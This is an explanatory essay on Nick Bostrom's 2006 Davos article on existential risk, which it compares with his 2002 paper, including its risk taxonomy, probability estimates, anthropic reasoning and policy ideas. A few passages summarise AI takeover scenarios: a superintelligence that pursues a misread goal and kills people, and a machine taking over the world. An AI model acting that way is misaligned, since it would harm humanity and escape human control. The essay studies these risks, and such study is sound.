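# Nick Bostrom's "Dinosaurs, Dodos, Humans?" (2006): existential risk explained to policymakers

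## Before 2006: the 2002 paper and the World Economic Forum's invitation

*Dinosaurs, Dodos, Humans?* is a two-page article by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about how the human species might end and what people could do to prevent it. He wrote it by invitation for *Global Agenda*, the annual publication of the World Economic Forum, whose meeting in Davos, Switzerland, brings together heads of government and companies. The article appeared in January 2006, when Bostrom was director of the Future of Humanity Institute, a small research group he had founded at Oxford University the year before. Much of it condenses a far longer paper, "Existential Risks", which he had first presented in 2001 to a very different audience.

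### The magazine and the institute

The Forum gave *Global Agenda* to the people who attended its meeting. On the eve of that January's meeting, Lagorce (2006) reported in *African Hunger Falls off Agenda* that they would include the German chancellor Angela Merkel, the Afghan president Hamid Karzai, the British finance minister Gordon Brown, the financier George Soros and Bill Gates of Microsoft. Lagorce expected them to talk about oil prices, the American budget deficit, the rise of China and India, and a world economy without Alan Greenspan. According to the World Bank's post *The Global Agenda*, the other contributors to the issue with Bostrom's article included the bank's president, Paul Wolfowitz, the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Jagdish Bhagwati, the linguist Noam Chomsky and the actress Angelina Jolie.

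The issue became notorious for another article, by Mazin Qumsiyeh, which ran under the headline "Boycott Israel". According to OODA Loop (2006), the organisers took the magazine off the shelves at Davos and apologised. Klaus Schwab, the Forum's founder, disowned the article in an e-mail to participants, which National Review (2006) reprinted. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported that on 3 February he promised to shut the magazine down. Bostrom's essay, on pages 230 and 231, therefore appeared in what Schwab meant to be the last issue, and it is not known how many delegates read it.

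The Future of Humanity Institute was barely running. Sandberg (2024), one of its long-serving researchers, recalls in his history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that it had an initial term of three years and was first paid for by James Martin, who funded a new school at Oxford for the study of the 21st century. In its early period it had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. An early page of its website, marked as under construction, lists global catastrophic risks first among four research programmes. But the institute's first big project was an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement, and Sandberg admits that staff sometimes had to work on less relevant topics to pay the bills.

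### The paper of 2001 and 2002

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) thanks the audience that heard an earlier version in April 2001 at a Palo Alto gathering of the Foresight Institute, which is devoted to the prospects of nanotechnology. He then posted a longer text for the institute's readers. In his notice, *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he asked for comments and wondered whether the text might grow into a white paper for them. The peer-reviewed *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published the paper in March 2002, when Bostrom was at Yale.

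Bostrom wrote the 2002 paper for futurists and for academics willing to read them. He discusses self-replicating robots and the freezing of the dead for later revival with little introduction. He does defend including one risk, that we live in a computer simulation and somebody switches it off, but on the ground that leaving it out would be intellectually dishonest, which is not the first argument one would use with policymakers. The paper also has a long section on policy, so he had governments in mind even then, though they were not his immediate audience.

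Bostrom starts by measuring the size of a risk by its scope, intensity and probability. Scope is whether the risk threatens one person, a local group, or everyone, including our successors. Intensity is how badly it would affect each of them. Probability is the best subjective estimate of how likely the outcome is, given current knowledge. (In a footnote, he suggests market betting odds as an illustration, but notes that only a fool would bet on human extinction, since nobody could collect.) He then combines scope and intensity into a grid of six cells and gives an example for each.

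| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Bostrom's "endurable" category includes severe catastrophes, such as a world war fought with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years, because humanity as a whole could eventually recover from either. Such an empire could still be terminal at the local scale, for the people it persecuted. An outcome is terminal if its victims cannot recover, even if they survive. For a single person, Bostrom counts a life sentence in prison as terminal.

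The paper is about the bottom right-hand cell. Bostrom defines a risk as existential if the bad outcome could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Because the definition includes curtailed potential, humanity could suffer an existential disaster with every human being still alive. A catastrophe that killed most of the world's population would not be existential if the survivors could rebuild and go on to do whatever humanity would otherwise have done. Bostrom excludes a smaller nuclear war, such as one between India and Pakistan, for this reason.

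### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

He then sorts existential risks into four classes. The names come from T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men", in which the world ends with a whimper, and from the title of a book on general relativity by the philosopher John Earman.

A bang is the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life in a relatively sudden disaster, whether accidental or deliberate. Bostrom lists eleven kinds, roughly in order of how likely he thought each was to cause our extinction, and offers the order as a starting point for discussion. The first is the deliberate misuse of molecular nanotechnology, a hypothetical technology for building things with atomic precision. He thought a mature form of it would let someone make bacteria-sized robots that feed on organic matter and copy themselves until they had eaten the biosphere. He expected such a robot to be considerably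 easier to design than a worldwide defence against it, so the weapon would probably exist for years before the defence did. Governments would also find it harder to police than nuclear weapons, since making it would require no rare isotopes or large factory. Nuclear war is second on the list, the shutdown of a simulation we may be living in is third, and a badly programmed superintelligence (a machine far more capable than any human) is fourth.

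In a crunch, human life continues in some form but humankind permanently loses its potential to develop into what Bostrom calls posthumanity. This could happen if civilisation collapsed after using up the coal, oil and ores that were easy to reach, because the survivors might be unable to rebuild an industrial economy without them. Bostrom rated crunches as much less probable than bangs.

Shrieks are odder, in that some form of posthumanity does arrive, but it covers only "an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable". Bostrom's leading example starts with an upload, a human mind transferred from a brain to a computer that emulates it. An upload can run faster on better hardware and can also improve its own design. Each improved version is better at finding the next improvement, and if the process is quick enough, one person reaches superhuman intelligence while everybody else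 stays roughly where they were. If that person then stops anyone else from uploading, the world's future reflects the preferences of a single egoist.

In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises but evolves, gradually and irrevocably, until the things we value have either vanished or survive only to a tiny fraction of the degree that was possible. The scenario Bostrom took most seriously was evolutionary. Among minds that can copy themselves at will, those that spend resources on unproductive pleasures lose ground to those that don't, and eventually there may be nobody left who does anything for its own sake.

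Three of these four definitions depend on the word "posthuman". Bostrom uses it to describe a society of technologically enhanced beings that we might one day be able to become, with much longer lives and much greater physical and intellectual capacities than ours. Even if humans lived on for a million years, healthy and at peace, but with roughly the technology of 2002, the definitions would class that as a crunch, and therefore an existential disaster. Bostrom accepts this. He lists "technological arrest" as one of the crunches, and later in the paper he remarks that a failure to develop technological civilisation would itself be an existential disaster.

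I don't think a reader has to agree with him on this to use the basic definition, which refers only to "potential" without specifying what the potential is for. Someone who sees nothing wrong with staying human could still call a permanent tyranny an existential disaster. They would need a different account of what had been lost, though, which Bostrom does not offer in this paper. He acknowledges that values come in at other points too. He observes that if a desirable future is one that includes as many as possible of the people now alive, even a smooth transition to posthumanity would count as a shriek if it took eighty years, because nearly all of them would be dead by the end. He does not resolve this problem. The word "posthuman" does not appear in the essay he wrote for Davos.

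### Two ways to estimate the total

How likely is it that one of these things happens? Bostrom describes two complementary methods. The direct one is to go through the specific ways of failing, give each a probability, add the probabilities up and subtract the total from one:

P(success) = 1 − (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

Subtracting every p from 1 is correct if each p is the chance that this particular disaster is the one that ends humanity's prospects, since only one can. If each p is instead the chance of a disaster considered on its own, and the disasters are independent, the calculation has to multiply the chances of escaping each. For five dangers at 5% each, the two methods give similar chances of success (75% by subtraction and about 77% by multiplication). For twenty, subtraction gives zero and multiplication gives about 36%.

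The choice of formula made no difference to the paper, because Bostrom never did the calculation. He ranked his scenarios without putting numbers on them. To calculate, he would first have needed answers that nobody had, such as how much harder it is to design a foolproof defence against hostile nanorobots than to design the robots, and whether superintelligence would arrive before nanotechnology.

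The indirect method tries to get round this ignorance by reasoning from general facts about our situation. The best known is that we see no sign of extraterrestrial life, which is called the Fermi paradox. If life had arisen on a large share of Earth-like planets and usually gone on to colonise space in ways our instruments can detect, we would have noticed. So there must be at least one step between a habitable planet and a visible civilisation that almost nothing gets past, which Bostrom calls the Great Filter. We may have been lucky enough to pass it already, but if it lies ahead, perhaps nearly every civilisation that reaches a certain level of technology destroys itself.

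Bostrom doubted that this settles much, because there are several good candidates for a filter in the past, such as the first self-replicating molecules and the origin of complex cells. As long as any of them might be improbable enough, the absence of visible alien civilizations is poor evidence about our future. Discovering independently evolved life on another planet would change that. It would be bad news, especially if we found fossils of multicellular animals on Mars, because it would show that the early steps are not so hard, which makes it more likely that the hard one is still to come.

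Bostrom also discusses the observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only survivors can examine the evidence. Our long survival does not show that life on Earth is robust, because even if life had died out early on the vast majority of planets like ours, any observers would be living on one of the exceptions. According to the related Doomsday argument, if we think of ourselves as a random sample from all the humans who will ever live, we are unlikely to be among the very first, so there are probably not vast numbers still to come. Bostrom explains this argument but does not use it, because he thinks our actual case does not meet its conditions. He also suspects what he calls a good-story bias. Films and novels are full of invasions that heroes repel but contain very few sudden extinctions without warning or aftermath, so this duller possibility seems less realistic than it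 is.

He concludes from these arguments that it would be misguided to put the probability of existential disaster below 25%, a figure he would repeat in Davos. He doesn't show how he gets from the arguments to the number. The direct method has no inputs, and by his own account we can't learn very much from the Great Filter and the Doomsday argument doesn't apply. He writes that he has no room to elaborate, and he calls the estimate his subjective opinion, which I think is the right label.

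### Two more papers before Davos

After the 2002 paper, Bostrom wrote two other pieces that he would draw on for the 2006 essay. In "Astronomical Waste", which the journal *Utilitas* published in 2003, he argued that the resources of the reachable universe could support so many worthwhile lives that every delay in using them is an enormous loss. He concluded that safety should still take priority over faster technological progress, because extinction would forfeit the whole future and not just the small part lost to a delay. The essay's image of suns shining on empty rooms comes from the opening of that paper.

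The passage on evolution in "Dinosaurs, Dodos, Humans?" goes back to *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), which develops a "whimper" scenario that Bostrom had sketched in an appendix two years earlier. He argues that although evolution has so far produced minds, language and science, it may not go on producing things we approve of, and he gives two scenarios. In one, uploads hire out more and more of their mental functions to specialised modules because it is cheaper, until the economy runs without any conscious beings. In the other, consciousness survives, but the fittest workers are those who do nothing but drudgery, and humour, art and friendship die out. Bostrom does not predict either outcome; he claims only that we have no strong reason to rule out that evolution is heading that way by default.

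If it is, he argued in 2004, humanity could escape only by taking control of its own evolution. This would require a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, which might or might not be a world government. Two years later he told the readers of *Global Agenda* about the evolutionary danger but not the remedy. The only world government he described to them was a totalitarian one, which he included among the disasters.

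## January 2006: what the essay says about the dangers

Bostrom's first example of a man-made existential risk is the test of the first atomic bomb in July 1945. Some of the people who built the bomb had worried that it might "ignite" the atmosphere. Nitrogen nuclei in the heated air would react with each other and release energy, which would heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction round the planet. According to Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, three Manhattan Project scientists summarised in a 1946 report why this doesn't happen. At any temperature, hot air loses energy as radiation faster than the reactions can replace it.

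Bostrom argues that the test was still an existential risk. A risk exists, he writes, if a bad outcome has some subjective probability given what people know at the time, even if it later proves to have been physically impossible. He takes the passage almost word for word from his 2002 paper, but now writes only that the test "may have been" the first such risk. In a footnote to the 2002 paper, he called this view of risk the core wisdom of the precautionary principle and added that stronger versions of the principle, such as rules about who bears the burden of proof, easily become simplistic.

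The magazine editors' heading for the passage, "Perception is reality", is misleading because fear alone does not create a risk in Bostrom's sense. The risk depends on the probability that the available knowledge supports, so a good calculation can reduce it without changing anything in the world. In the same spirit, the 1946 report used worst-case assumptions wherever there was uncertainty, still found a chain reaction unlikely, and recommended further work because the argument was complicated and the experimental evidence thin.

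The definition sets a very low bar. Almost any new technology has some chance of disaster that can't be ruled out, so a policymaker who hears that something is an existential risk learns little without an estimate of its probability. Bostrom gives no figure for the bomb test, and of the separate hazards he then lists, he puts a number only on asteroid impacts.

### What our survival proves

Bostrom argues that because humans have survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, one is unlikely to wipe us out in the next hundred. We have no such record of surviving the dangers we are now creating, so he concludes that the most serious existential risks of this century are man-made.

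The first step is subject to an observation selection effect, since only survivors can look back. Bostrom raised this objection himself in 2002, a paragraph after giving the same argument. He wrote that natural extinction "could seem unlikely", warned against dismissing it too quickly, and said the theory needed to settle the question did not yet exist. In 2006 he wrote that natural extinction "is unlikely" and left out the objection.

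He had published a version of the objection weeks earlier. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) said it was a mistake to infer from the Earth's long survival that cosmic events that would destroy or sterilise a whole planet are rare. They argued instead that if such events were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the universe's history, because regions of space would seldom stay unharmed for long. The Earth formed rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. From this they concluded, with 99.9% confidence, that such catastrophes strike a given place less than once in a billion years. A reply, *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, rejects the conclusion as a fundamental error because it depends on a hypothesis about catastrophes that does not hold for most of the mechanisms they discuss. Even if their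 bound is right, it doesn't cover an eruption or an epidemic that killed every human being but left the planet habitable, so it can't replace the argument in the essay.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) gives a worked example of how large the bias could be. Suppose a gigantic volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a million years, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving it. Only about 9% of the possible histories in which humans survive to the end contain an eruption, so survivors who judged the danger from their own past would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The factor grows as the event becomes deadlier, and if nobody could survive the event, the past record cannot be used to estimate its probability.

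In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall did the calculation that the essay lacks. If the annual rate of natural extinction is a constant μ, the probability of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be less than one in a million, so they treat any higher rate as practically excluded. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten, so they are only modestly confident that the true rate is lower. If they count from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the same one-in-ten standard gives a bound of 1 in 870,000. Over a century, these three bounds correspond to extinction probabilities of roughly 0.7%, 0.1% and 0.01%.

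The last figure is the most striking and the least secure, because it combines the weaker standard of confidence with the assumption that our ancestors' extinction rate was the same as ours. The highest estimate they cite for mammals, 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, is higher than that figure, at about 1 in 560,000 a year. Either number gives context for Bostrom's opening remark that something like 99.9% of all species that ever lived are extinct (in 2002 he had said 99%). At mammalian rates, a species will almost certainly die out eventually, but the chance that it does so in any particular century is tiny.

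Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tested whether the selection effect could distort their result. They supposed that early humans had to pass some further step, such as language or writing, before anyone could study the past, and that this step came by chance. If the extinction rate were very high, the species that survived to study their past would be those that took the step unusually fast, and they would look back on perhaps a thousand years rather than our 200,000. In this model, the result of their strictest test changes by a factor of only about 1.2, however slowly observers tend to arise. The bias becomes severe only if intelligence like ours almost never appears until some fixed time close to 200,000 years has passed. They find that implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread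 in Europe and western Asia. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the bias does not exist at all. The theory is still in dispute, but Bostrom's conclusion about natural risk now has much better support than he gave it.

Without a long record, we can't set a low upper limit on man-made risk, but that isn't evidence that the risk is high. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues admit that the man-made half of their comparison relies far more on speculation. As an illustration, they cite President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis were between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk of extinction that year was more than four times their most conservative bound on natural risk. The one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption, but the example shows that even a small chance of extinction from nuclear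 war could make man-made risk exceed natural risk.

Bostrom also writes that, because we are still here, we know no existential disaster has ever occurred. This is a slip, because his definition also covers disasters that leave people alive.

### The hazards and what changed

The table follows the essay's order. Bostrom ranked the bangs in 2002, but he does not say that this order is a ranking.

| Hazard in 2006 | Its place in 2002 |
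|---|---|
| Designer pathogens | Bang, fifth |
| Accidents in particle accelerators | Bang, eighth |
| Nuclear war | Bang, second |
| Molecular nanotechnology | Bang, first if deliberate and sixth if accidental |
| Self-improving computers more intelligent than humans | Bang, fourth, and also a shriek |
| Something unforeseen | A catch-all in every class |
| Totalitarian world government | Crunch or shriek |
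| Evolution that eliminates what we value | Whimper |
| Cultural stagnation and debasement | No separate entry |
| Robotic probes that use up the cosmos | Whimper |
| Asteroid impact | Bang, tenth |
| Runaway global warming | Bang, eleventh |

Pathogens now come first, and Bostrom writes that a dangerous one would be virulent, spread easily, incubate for a long time and resist medication. He leaves out the evidence he had used in 2002. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice had accidentally produced a mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones, and the work soon appeared in the open literature. He also leaves out the "tyrant, terrorist, or lunatic" who might release such a pathogen. He writes that nanotechnology could produce powerful new weapons, but doesn't mention the one he had most feared, a microscopic robot that eats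 the biosphere.

Bostrom says of particle accelerators that "unexpected and potentially catastrophic things could happen", but does not mention that he had just helped to estimate how unlikely this is. He and Tegmark had assumed, following earlier work, that cosmic rays would set off any such disaster at least a thousand times as often as accelerators do. They combined this with their estimate of at most one catastrophe in a billion years to put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion a year, which they called reassuringly small. The reply to their paper shows that this figure was open to challenge, but a reader in Davos would not have known it existed.

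Bostrom's view of nuclear war changed in substance. In 2002 he had argued that all-out war could be an existential risk because nobody could rule it out, its effects on the climate were poorly understood, and civilisation might collapse even if some people survived. In 2006 he judges that existing stockpiles are "probably insufficient to cause human extinction", and places the danger in larger arsenals that a future arms race might produce. This judgement about extinction may well be sound. But "probably" leaves some subjective probability of extinction, which is enough for an existential risk by the standard of the bomb test, and he no longer discusses a collapse from which the survivors never recover.

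Superintelligence was cut back more than any other hazard. In the 2002 paper, Bostrom had explained that its designers might mistake a subgoal for the final goal. Asked to solve a mathematical problem, the machine might turn all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who had asked. He classed this as a "bang". In the "shriek" scenarios, the machine takes over and carries out faulty goals, or a small group of people controls the first superintelligence and uses it to impose their own values on the world. He thought a conventional war between humans and robots of roughly human ability extremely unlikely. In the essay for Davos, he only asks what would happen if we built computers that were more intelligent than humans and could improve themselves. He doesn't answer the question, so a reader new to the subject would not learn why such a computer might be dangerous.

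Machine minds come up again in the passage on evolution, where Bostrom warns that evolution among machine intelligences or human uploads could be extremely rapid. He doesn't explain what an upload is. He had reasoned in 2002 that human generations take at least fifteen years or so, whereas digital minds can copy themselves almost instantly and rewrite themselves when they foresee what they will need to compete. The robotic probes are an extreme case of the same idea, for which the 2002 paper cites the economist Robin Hanson. In an uncoordinated race to colonise space, the replicators that use all their resources to make and launch more copies would win.

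In 2002 Bostrom classed a totalitarian world government as a crunch or a shriek, depending on whether it kept humanity from becoming posthuman. In the 2006 essay it is the first example of a "whimper", a word he now uses in more or less its everyday sense, which is easier to follow. The government in the example uses surveillance and mind control to make rebellion impossible. It also bans technology for enhancing human capacities, and Bostrom presents the ban as part of what deprives humanity of its potential. The essay therefore keeps the 2002 view that we ought to become something more than human, although it drops the word "posthuman".

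Bostrom dropped some scenarios altogether, such as hostile aliens, an uploaded mind that takes over the world, and the shutdown of a simulation we may be living in. He had defended including the simulation scenario in 2002.

Bostrom returned to all three later in 2006, when he spoke at the Singularity Summit, a meeting about the prospect of machines overtaking human intelligence. The talk's title mentioned AI, but he told the audience he would talk mainly about existential risks (transcript in Bostrom 2007, *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed*). Badly programmed superintelligence was second on his list of bangs. He said the danger was easiest to see if machine intelligence took off very rapidly, but that a slower transition could also be a threat. He suggested research on "Friendly AI" among other possible measures. He also mentioned the "very reassuring upper bound" on physics disasters.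 As in Davos, he relied on our long survival of natural hazards and did not raise the selection objection.

### Four estimates

To show that the total risk is high, Bostrom quotes four authors, one of them himself.

| Author | Estimate | Of what | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Leslie, philosopher | More than 30% | Human extinction | Within 500 years |
| Martin Rees, astronomer | At least 50% | The end of our present civilisation | By 2100 |
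| Richard Posner, judge | "greater than is commonly supposed" | The risk in general | Not stated |
| Nick Bostrom | At least 25% | Existential disaster | Not stated |

These estimates can't be compared directly. At a constant rate, Leslie's 30% over five centuries is about 7% per century. His own wording was also more optimistic than the essay suggests. The engineer Ronald Bracewell, reviewing Leslie's book in Times Higher Education (*Apocalypse sooner or later*, 1996), quoted him as saying that our chance of surviving the next five centuries was "encouragingly high, perhaps as high as 70 per cent". Bracewell complained that after long chapters on individual dangers, Leslie had not combined their probabilities by any standard method but had merely reported what he felt inclined to say.

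A worse problem is that Leslie's figure may depend on the Doomsday argument, which Bostrom had declined in 2002 to apply to our actual case. In *The end is nigh*, Leslie (1996) explained that he had at first put the risk over five centuries at only about 5%, and raised it to 40% because of that argument. If the book's 30% has the same origin, then on Bostrom's own view Leslie's evidence supports something nearer 5%, or 1% per century.

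The sentence Bostrom quotes from Rees is about whether "our present civilization on Earth" will survive the century, not about existential risk. Civilisation could collapse without the species dying out or losing its long-term potential. In *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, a review of Rees's book, Tickell quotes the same sentence and doubts it, because he has more faith in human ingenuity once people recognise a problem. In Vision's *X-Risks and Human Destiny*, an interviewer asked Rees for the basis of the figure. He replied that it can't really be calculated, but that he saw at least a 50% risk of "a very severe setback to our civilization". Many setbacks of that kind would be what Bostrom calls a global catastrophe. Bostrom quotes Rees accurately, but he does so in a list of estimates of existential risk, where a hurried reader could easily take the figure for even odds of extinction.

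Posner's remark is compatible with almost any number, since people commonly suppose that the risk is close to zero.

Bostrom's own figure of 25% has no deadline in either text. A 25% chance of disaster at any time in the future is much less alarming than a 25% chance this century. In 2002 Bostrom added that "the best estimate may be considerably higher". In 2006 he left this out and wrote that he had "argued" for the figure, which overstates what the 2002 paper did. He was franker at the Summit, where he told the audience that all these numbers were "really grabbed from a hat, to some extent".

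Bostrom concedes in the essay that people who think the risk is large might be more likely to publish books about it. (The version reposted by the IEET, a think tank concerned with emerging technologies, has "are more likely".) In the next sentence he nevertheless claims that "everybody who has seriously looked at the issue agrees that the risks are considerable". The concession weakens this claim more than he acknowledges. At the Summit he counted "pretty much the only four books" on the subject in a decade, and if only people who wrote one of them count as having looked seriously, the claim excludes anyone who looked, found little to worry about and turned to other work. The four writers also did not reach their views independently. Bostrom's 2002 paper cites Leslie's book repeatedly, calls it excellent and thanks Leslie for his comments.

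So the agreement is weak evidence for any particular number, but it does show that a few able people had thought about the risk and were worried, which is a reason to investigate further. Bostrom asks for little more than that. He writes that even a 5% or 1% probability of extinction would be worth taking seriously, given what is at stake.

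## January 2006: why the risks are neglected and what leaders were asked to do

Bostrom calls the subject of existential risk "remarkably neglected" and gives one explanation in the essay. He argues that people learned to handle danger by trial and error, on recurring hazards such as wild animals, hostile tribes, influenza and car accidents. None of these settled the long-term fate of the species, so there was always another chance to do better. Nobody has had an existential disaster to learn from, and he thinks it "likely" that neither biology nor culture has equipped us to manage the risk of one. Bostrom had stated this last claim as fact in 2002, and it also appears as fact in the version of the essay reposted by the IEET.

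The hedged wording is better. Bostrom's list of familiar hazards includes Chernobyl and Bhopal, which are too recent to have shaped our biology. At least some of the learning must therefore be cultural, and cultures can also learn by calculation. Physicists worked out by calculation why an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, and astronomers look for large asteroids although no one has seen one hit the Earth. In a footnote to the 2002 paper, Bostrom says that small meteor impacts help us estimate how often large ones occur, whereas most of the serious existential risks have no milder version to study. His explanation therefore works best for technologies that do not exist yet.

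Bostrom argued in 2002, though not for Davos, that if nobody can learn from the first mistake, governments can't wait to see what happens and then limit the damage. They have to foresee the danger and pay for prevention, which he warned would have moral as well as economic costs.

The earlier paper gave four more reasons for the neglect. The first is that safety from extinction is a global public good, which everyone enjoys whether or not they paid for it. A country with 1% of the world's people that pays for a protective measure bears the whole cost but receives about 1% of the benefit, so each country does better by leaving the job to others. The country's share is smaller still if we count future generations, who also benefit but cannot contribute. The other three reasons are that many of the gravest risks come from future technologies that people had only begun to understand, that studying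 these risks takes speculation across several disciplines, and that the subject is depressing. Of the four, the essay touches only on the last, when Bostrom closes by advising against indulging in "gloomy despondency".

### What people say about extinction

Later psychology experiments bear on these explanations, although they did not directly test the trial-and-error hypothesis. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. Most ranked them in that order. The researchers then asked those people whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead, or between 80% and 100% dead. Anyone who chose the second was treating extinction as uniquely bad, since the first step kills four times as many people. The comparison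 comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought the second difference was greater but expected most people to disagree.

They did. The researchers also tried four variations, each on a separate group, and repeated the experiment in the United States. The table gives the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad.

| What participants read | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
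| 80% or 100% of people die | 23% | 19% |
| The same, with zebras | 44% | 35% |
| 80% or 100% of people become sterile | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% |
| People die, but any survivors' descendants will enjoy a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths, and that many don't think about the lost future unless someone brings it up. In both countries, a one-paragraph reminder of that future doubled the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad. The sterilisation result is less certain, because the American difference fell just short of statistical significance. Of 28 people who regarded reducing existential risk as their most important cause, 24 found extinction uniquely bad without the reminder.

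Bostrom says existential risks are neglected because we lack the means to manage them, whereas the experiment suggests that many people do not see them as a separate category. For these people, the number of dead matters more than the distinction he drew in 2002 between a global disaster that humanity can recover from and one that it can't.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked why people don't put extinction first. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant at 15%, so disbelief doesn't seem to explain it. Fatalism doesn't seem to either, since 92% of the Americans in one survey thought humanity could do something to reduce the risk at least slightly. They also thought the world should spend far more on it, with a median answer of 11% of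 global income. Yet when a second group of Americans ranked eight social issues, preventing extinction came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

The participants said that extinction would have to be much more likely to deserve first place, with a median threshold of 30% in the United States and 40% in China. Coleman and colleagues tried to change these views in two ways. They asked some people to think first about a risk to a city of one million, which lowered the median threshold from 20% to 9.5%. They gave others a 10 to 15 minute course in multiplying the probability of an outcome by its size. Neither exercise changed how people ranked extinction against other issues, and those who took the course lowered their estimates of how likely extinction was.

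These answers depend heavily on the question. In the same survey that produced the 5% estimate, 63% agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority of governments, but they were not asked to weigh it against other priorities. People also struggle with small probabilities, so the 5% may not mean much. Still, if the public already wants more spending than there is, public indifference cannot be the whole explanation. The public-good problem fits these results better. Voters can favour protecting humanity and still prefer a hospital, because the hospital's benefits stay in their own country. Bostrom left this explanation out of his article, even though he was writing for heads of government, who were best placed to act on it.

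The Forum's own *Global Risks 2006* shows that an institution can overlook extinction for reasons other than squeamishness. The report covered only the years to 2015. Its highest severity class began at one million deaths or $1 trillion, so an influenza pandemic that killed a million people would have received the same rating as human extinction, which would kill 6,500 times as many. Its list of technological risks included nanotechnology and electromagnetic fields, which suggests that unfamiliarity alone did not keep a hazard out. A ten-year horizon is reasonable for a company or an elected government, and few people in 2006 expected superintelligence or mature nanotechnology by 2015. But most of the dangers in Bostrom's essay would arrive later than that, if they arrived at all, and a report with this horizon and severity scale could not have ranked them.

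Economists had hardly studied the question either. Jason Matheny, a health economist, searched two large databases of economics and social science and found "virtually nothing" on the cost-effectiveness of reducing extinction risk, according to his paper's introduction, quoted in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Jason G. Matheny, MBA, MPH*. He wondered whether scholars thought extinction was impossible, inevitable or beyond our control, or whether methodological problems had deterred them.

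### What Bostrom asked for

Bostrom first asks for research. He finds it sad that humanity has not spent "even a few million dollars" on thinking about how to ensure its own survival. He must mean research on the problem as a whole, because individual hazards already had budgets of that size. Resources' *The Case of the Menacing Asteroid*, which discusses Richard Posner's 2004 book, puts American spending on asteroid detection alone at about $4 million a year.

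Asteroids are also Bostrom's main example of what governments can do. NASA was mapping those larger than one kilometre across in its Spaceguard Survey, and with enough warning a rocket carrying a nuclear charge might deflect one. Bostrom considers this a very small risk and says an object would have to be "considerably larger" than a kilometre to threaten the species, which means many of the impacts the survey guards against would be lesser disasters. Asteroids were still a useful example for Davos because scientists could measure the risk and the programme already existed.

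He then argues that protection against extinction often brings benefits sooner, because it also works against what he calls global catastrophic risks, which could kill tens or hundreds of millions of people without ending humanity. A survey for the largest asteroids will also find somewhat smaller ones. Defences against engineered pathogens might help in a natural pandemic, and research on runaway global warming would improve our understanding of moderate warming, which is much more likely.

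This is a shrewd way around the public-good problem because it gives a government reasons to act that its own voters will recognise. But it doesn't help with dangers that have no everyday version. The essay omits one of the four hazards Bostrom had ranked highest in 2002, the shutdown of a simulation. He suggests nothing beyond more research for the other three, which are hostile nanotechnology, nuclear war and badly programmed superintelligence. A delegate who wanted to act on the essay immediately could have funded astronomers, vaccines and climate science, all of which already had advocates.

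### What he left out

The policy section of the 2002 paper is much bolder. Bostrom wanted an international framework through which all countries would share the cost of reducing existential risk. He doubted that treaties would be enough, because a ban that most countries obey gives little protection if even one country ignores it. Paying the remaining countries to join may also fail, since each has a reason to hold out for more.

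He therefore argued that powerful states should be ready to use preemptive force as a last resort. In his example, a leading laboratory has just built a general-purpose assembler, a machine that can make a wide range of objects atom by atom. Designs for destructive replicators are already on the internet, a defence is years away, and other laboratories will soon have assemblers too. Most countries accept limits and inspections, but a few refuse. He wrote that the coalition of countries that accept should first try persuasion and pressure, and then "force or the threat of force". He held that unregulated development would itself count as an act of aggression. He wanted the intervention to be no larger than necessary and suggested compensating the population of the country attacked. He also urged democracies to debate the principle in advance, because there might be no chance to act after the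 first visible demonstration of the danger.

The reasoning is hard to fault if one accepts the example's assumption that everybody knows how dangerous the technology is. Real governments would have to act on subjective probabilities, which can be badly wrong. By January 2006 the United States had been fighting for almost three years in Iraq, which it had invaded over weapons that turned out not to exist. Bostrom doesn't say why he dropped the proposal, but many of the magazine's readers would have thought of Iraq.

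Differential technological development is the most original of the omitted ideas. Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but possible to influence how fast different technologies arrive and in what order. He argued that governments should try to slow the dangerous ones and speed up those that protect against them. In biology, this would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, sensors and protective equipment while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. In nanotechnology, it would mean having defences in place before many independent powers have the means to attack.

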